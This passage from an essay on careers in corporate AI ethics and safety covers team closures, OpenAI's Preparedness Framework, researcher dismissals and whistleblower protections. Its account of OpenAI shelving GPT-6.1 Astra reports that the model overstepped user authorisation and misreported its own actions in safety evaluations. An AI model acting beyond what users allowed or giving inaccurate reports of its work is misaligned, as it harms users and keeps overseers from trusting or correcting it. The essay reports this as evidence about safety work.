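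OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report. The two sides disagree about whether these people still form a team but, as Constantin pointed out, they agree that different people now lead the work on different risks.

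Constantin objected that "no single team now holds the whole picture." If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain should still see all of it, but one executive with many other duties is a poor substitute for a team. Having a Preparedness team did not guarantee a clear view either. In 2025, while the team still existed, a former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it, and that the company's safety procedures were "very siloed."

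The Preparedness team's authority had always been limited. When OpenAI (2023) set up the team, it also created a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, that group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Neither the team nor the advisory group had a veto to lose, but breaking up the team could weaken the evidence that reaches the group.

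The framework does give safety staff a threshold set in advance, which Ethics & Society lacked in the argument over Bing Image Creator. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI's rules require safeguards before development continues, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Staff who can show that a model may have reached that level do not also have to persuade executives to set a limit. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

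The rule seems to have mattered within days of the reported closure. On 7 August, OpenAI said that, after internal tests, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it announced a further pause in some model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

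In late September OpenAI went further and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). One concerned whether it stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported its actions. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

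This is the clearest public example at these companies of safety tests stopping a launch, and it came about two months after OpenAI reportedly broke up a safety team. It is strong evidence that reorganising such a team does not always leave its former members powerless. Safety staff could still affect a major release, at least when their head was senior enough to speak for the company.

OpenAI's executives had unusually strong reasons to listen, though, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Paying customers would also dislike the faults, since few businesses want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Ethics & Society had a harder case to make in 2022, because the people who typed artists' names into Bing Image Creator got the pictures they wanted, and the harm fell on painters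 who were not Microsoft's customers.

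## What the cases mean for a career inside a company

People who lose their place on an ethics team do not necessarily leave the field. Most of the Ethics & Society staff moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Twitter dismissed Rumman Chowdhury in November 2022, and by February 2023 she was a Responsible AI Fellow at Harvard. Her Atlantic essay, *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside*, recounts the takeover as she saw it. She had worked at the consultancy Accenture before Twitter and was well known in the field, so her case is a poor guide to what a junior colleague could expect.

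Chloé Bakalar, a political theorist, stayed at Meta for 21 months after it broke up the team she had joined. She started on that team, Responsible AI, in May 2019, according to *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's big companies don't need ethicists again") by the Chinese commentator 波波夫 (2026). She was Meta's chief ethicist from November 2021 to August 2025. She then became head of ethics at OpenAI and left in July 2026, after less than a year. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) reports her departure, citing the Financial Times. Her work at OpenAI covered ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness.

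A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that Bakalar was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company did not plan to replace her directly. OpenAI said that several research teams shared responsibility for AI ethics as they built models. Microsoft had made a similar argument in 2023, but it had moved ethics specialists into its product groups, while OpenAI had no other dedicated ethicist to move if Bakalar was the only one.

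波波夫 blames commercial pressure for Bakalar's departures from both Meta and OpenAI. The dates don't fit well for Meta, because she stayed for almost two years after the 2023 break-up that supposedly caused her to leave. The explanation is plausible for OpenAI, but Ramesh reported no reason from either Bakalar or the company.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," but did not say what information was involved. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

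The researchers gave their version of events in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

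Both accounts could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing the work the company hired them for. An outsider would have to see the rule and the messages to judge. The risk was foreseeable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warned that employees might worry about breaching confidentiality agreements when talking to outside reviewers, and recommended that managers explain exactly what those agreements cover.

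The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That would be a serious harm even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because staff who are unsure what they may say will probably avoid saying even things that are allowed.

### What ethics workers told researchers

Interview studies give a better idea of the ordinary job than the dismissals that make the news. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former responsible-AI workers at technology companies. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and four of the 25 would not allow a recording. The study therefore probably missed some of the people with the most to lose by talking.

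Few interviewees described open hostility. Product teams usually liked the idea of ethics work but said they had no time for it before launch. They often asked for help only after training a model, when changes were expensive. One engineer who had moved into ethics work said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch.

Company targets made this worse. An intern had to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone find such proof. He also had three bosses in three months. Reorganisations like these especially hurt ethics workers because they lack formal authority and so depend on knowing whom to persuade. The researchers separately contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team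 at their own company.

If no procedure requires anyone to stop a harmful launch, the person who notices the harm has to decide whether to object, and their promotion may depend on people who want to launch. One man, called Dave in the study, had started the ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower one day and saw that nothing protected him. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

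The problem was already present in late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Chowdhury, then at Accenture, was one of the researchers. Fourteen of the 26 worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers did not know how to mention this work in their performance reviews. A few interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

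More responsible-AI work is now part of people's formal jobs. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe individuals improvising, while later ones describe specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. But practitioners still often lack training and support from their organisations.

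Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft benefits if people believe the field is maturing. This is a reason for some caution, although the review also openly describes what remains wrong. It counts studies rather than vacancies, so applicants can't use it to judge whether jobs are becoming easier to find. Microsoft's own staff totals don't show this either.

Other recent work suggests that the emotional strain remains. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising fairness concerns at companies focused on speed. In a survey of software workers, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 75 of the 123 people (61%) who saw ethical problems in their software felt that their opinions on such problems were valued. That share is higher than the interviews might suggest, but the survey covered software workers in general, and most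 did not have jobs that required them to raise objections.

### How long a team lasts

An applicant could estimate how long an ethics team usually survives by taking the median lifespan of the teams that have closed. The estimate is rough because some of the starting dates are approximate.

| Team | Start | End | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Ethics & Society | April 2018, in its later form | March 2023 | 59 months |
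| Meta's Responsible AI team | By May 2019 | November 2023 | At least 54 months |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation | 2018, taken here as July | September 2022 | About 50 months |
| Twitter's META team | By May 2021 | November 2022 | At least 18 months |

With four teams, the median is halfway between the middle two:

(50 + 54) ÷ 2 = 52 months, or four years and four months

The median depends on uncertain dates. Benzinga reported that Meta's Responsible AI team started in 2020, which would lower the median to four years or less. Including OpenAI's short-lived teams would lower it further.

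Even with perfect dates, the table could not give a survival rate, because every team in it closed. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which has existed since 2019, is missing because it survived. Suppose companies founded ten teams in 2019, four closed after about 52 months, and six were still running in 2026. The median lifespan of the closed teams would be 52 months, yet a new team would have had a 60% chance of lasting seven years. To estimate the real chance, a researcher would have to start with every team founded in some period, including those still open.

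How long a team lasts is also different from how long its members stay employed. Bakalar kept working at Meta after her team had gone, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs although OpenAI still had a safety organisation. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had been with their employers for an average of five years and five months, longer than the median team in the table. That average includes years in other roles and leaves out people who had already quit, so it probably overstates how long people stay in the field. Still, someone with useful skills is more likely to face a reorganisation than sudden unemployment, at least at companies that behave like Microsoft and Meta rather than Twitter.

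### Working inside or outside

The main reason to join a company is to see products before the public does. Ethics & Society could test Bing Image Creator before its preview, while an outsider would have had to wait for the launch. Early access arguably achieved little in that case, but the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said their advice worked better when a team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build. One rarely mentioned "ethics" and instead offered to help engineers make a better product.

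That approach works less well when the harm falls on people who are not customers, as it did with Bing Image Creator.

Working inside a company also builds skills that other employers want. Former Ethics & Society members could move into user research and design because they already knew how to do those jobs. It is also common to move into responsible AI from other jobs. Of the 15 people in Rakova and colleagues' study with official responsible-AI roles, seven had transferred from other work at the same organisation, most often project management. An ordinary product job may therefore be a realistic way in for a newcomer.

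People outside companies are freer to publish and criticise. The users who first complained about Twitter's photo cropping needed nobody's permission to post their tests. But outsiders often depend on companies for access. Most academics could not afford Twitter's data, and METR could investigate OpenAI's agents closely because OpenAI had invited it in.

Employees sometimes do speak out. Twitter's META team published embarrassing results about its own employer. While Bakalar worked at OpenAI, she said in an interview that a single multi-billion-dollar corporation should not dictate the rules for a technology that affects billions of people, according to Ramesh. But an employer can withdraw this freedom, and an employee may not find out until they need it. People who want to study unreleased models will probably have to work inside a company or wait for an invitation, but those who expect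 to spend much of their time criticising companies in public would be better off elsewhere.

### Design, compliance and technical safety

"AI ethics" covers jobs with quite different prospects. People who work in design ethics, as the Ethics & Society team did, have transferable skills but little bargaining power, because the harms they find may not be illegal.

Compliance staff can point to a legal duty, and new laws should create steady work for them. Microsoft's employees analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting the company's internal AI rules, according to its 2026 transparency report, and the European Union has begun to enforce its AI Act. But new laws do not guarantee good work. In studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone with the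 expertise to do it. A legal purpose does not guarantee a team's survival either, as Meta broke up its Responsible AI team even though the team had turned towards compliance.

Technical safety staff test what models can do and whether they follow instructions. Their work has recently had the clearest effect on launches, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. But they also handle a company's most sensitive information, and all three people dismissed in October came from this field. Researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly quit in February 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up*. Technical safety may offer more influence than design ethics, but no more job security.

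### What protects staff who object

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 well-known whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage. These are ranges because some information was missing. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% had gone outside it by their last report.

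These percentages do not measure the risk of raising a concern at an AI company. The sample came from lists of famous whistleblowers, which leave out complaints that a manager quietly resolves. This is the same selection problem as with the closed teams, although here it probably exaggerates the danger.

An employee's legal protection depends heavily on the subject of the complaint. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law. California partly closed that gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The Act makes large developers of the most advanced models follow the safety frameworks they publish. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic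 danger or a breach of the Act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

The protection is narrow. It would not cover a designer who complained that an image generator copied living artists, or most of the work Ethics & Society did. The list of people to whom an employee may report does not include private evaluators such as METR. The European Union's AI Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches and builds on existing EU whistleblower rules. These rules cover more kinds of harm but still require a breach.

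Company policies can go further than the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic 90% for its "speak-up culture," citing its promises to let staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. The score was for written commitments, which a company can change. When Microsoft announced that its whistleblower policy now covered AI, it said it wanted employees to feel confident about reporting problems, but it did not explain which concerns qualify or what happens to someone who reports one.

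### Questions to ask before accepting a job

An applicant can learn a lot by asking who the team reports to and how often that has changed. Natasha Crampton reports to Microsoft's president, while a former Ethics & Society member in a design group reports to someone who has to ship a product. A team on its third manager in a year may struggle to get anything done, however senior that manager is.

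Another useful question is when the team last delayed a launch. The interviewer may not be able to name the product but should be able to describe what happened, including who made the decision when the product manager disagreed. In a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted staff and committees to have a veto that nobody could override. Few applicants will find a company that grants one, though GPT-6.1 Astra's case suggests that safety staff can affect a launch without it.

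An applicant can ask which law the company would break if it stopped doing this work. If the answer is "none," that need not rule out the job, but the applicant should plan for the next round of cuts, because a promise like Mark Zuckerberg's, to keep meeting Meta's legal obligations, would not cover the work.

Anyone who hopes to publish can ask who approves papers and whether the company has recently blocked one. Twitter's META team had to rush to publish its research before Musk arrived. An applicant can also ask to see any non-disparagement clause before signing, including any that would apply after they leave.

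Finally, an applicant should ask what protects someone who raises a concern, and get the answer in writing. Given Korbak's dispute with OpenAI, a safety researcher should find out, before first talking to an outside evaluator, what they may share, with whom, and who can settle a doubtful case. Contractors should check separately, because protections written for employees may not cover them.
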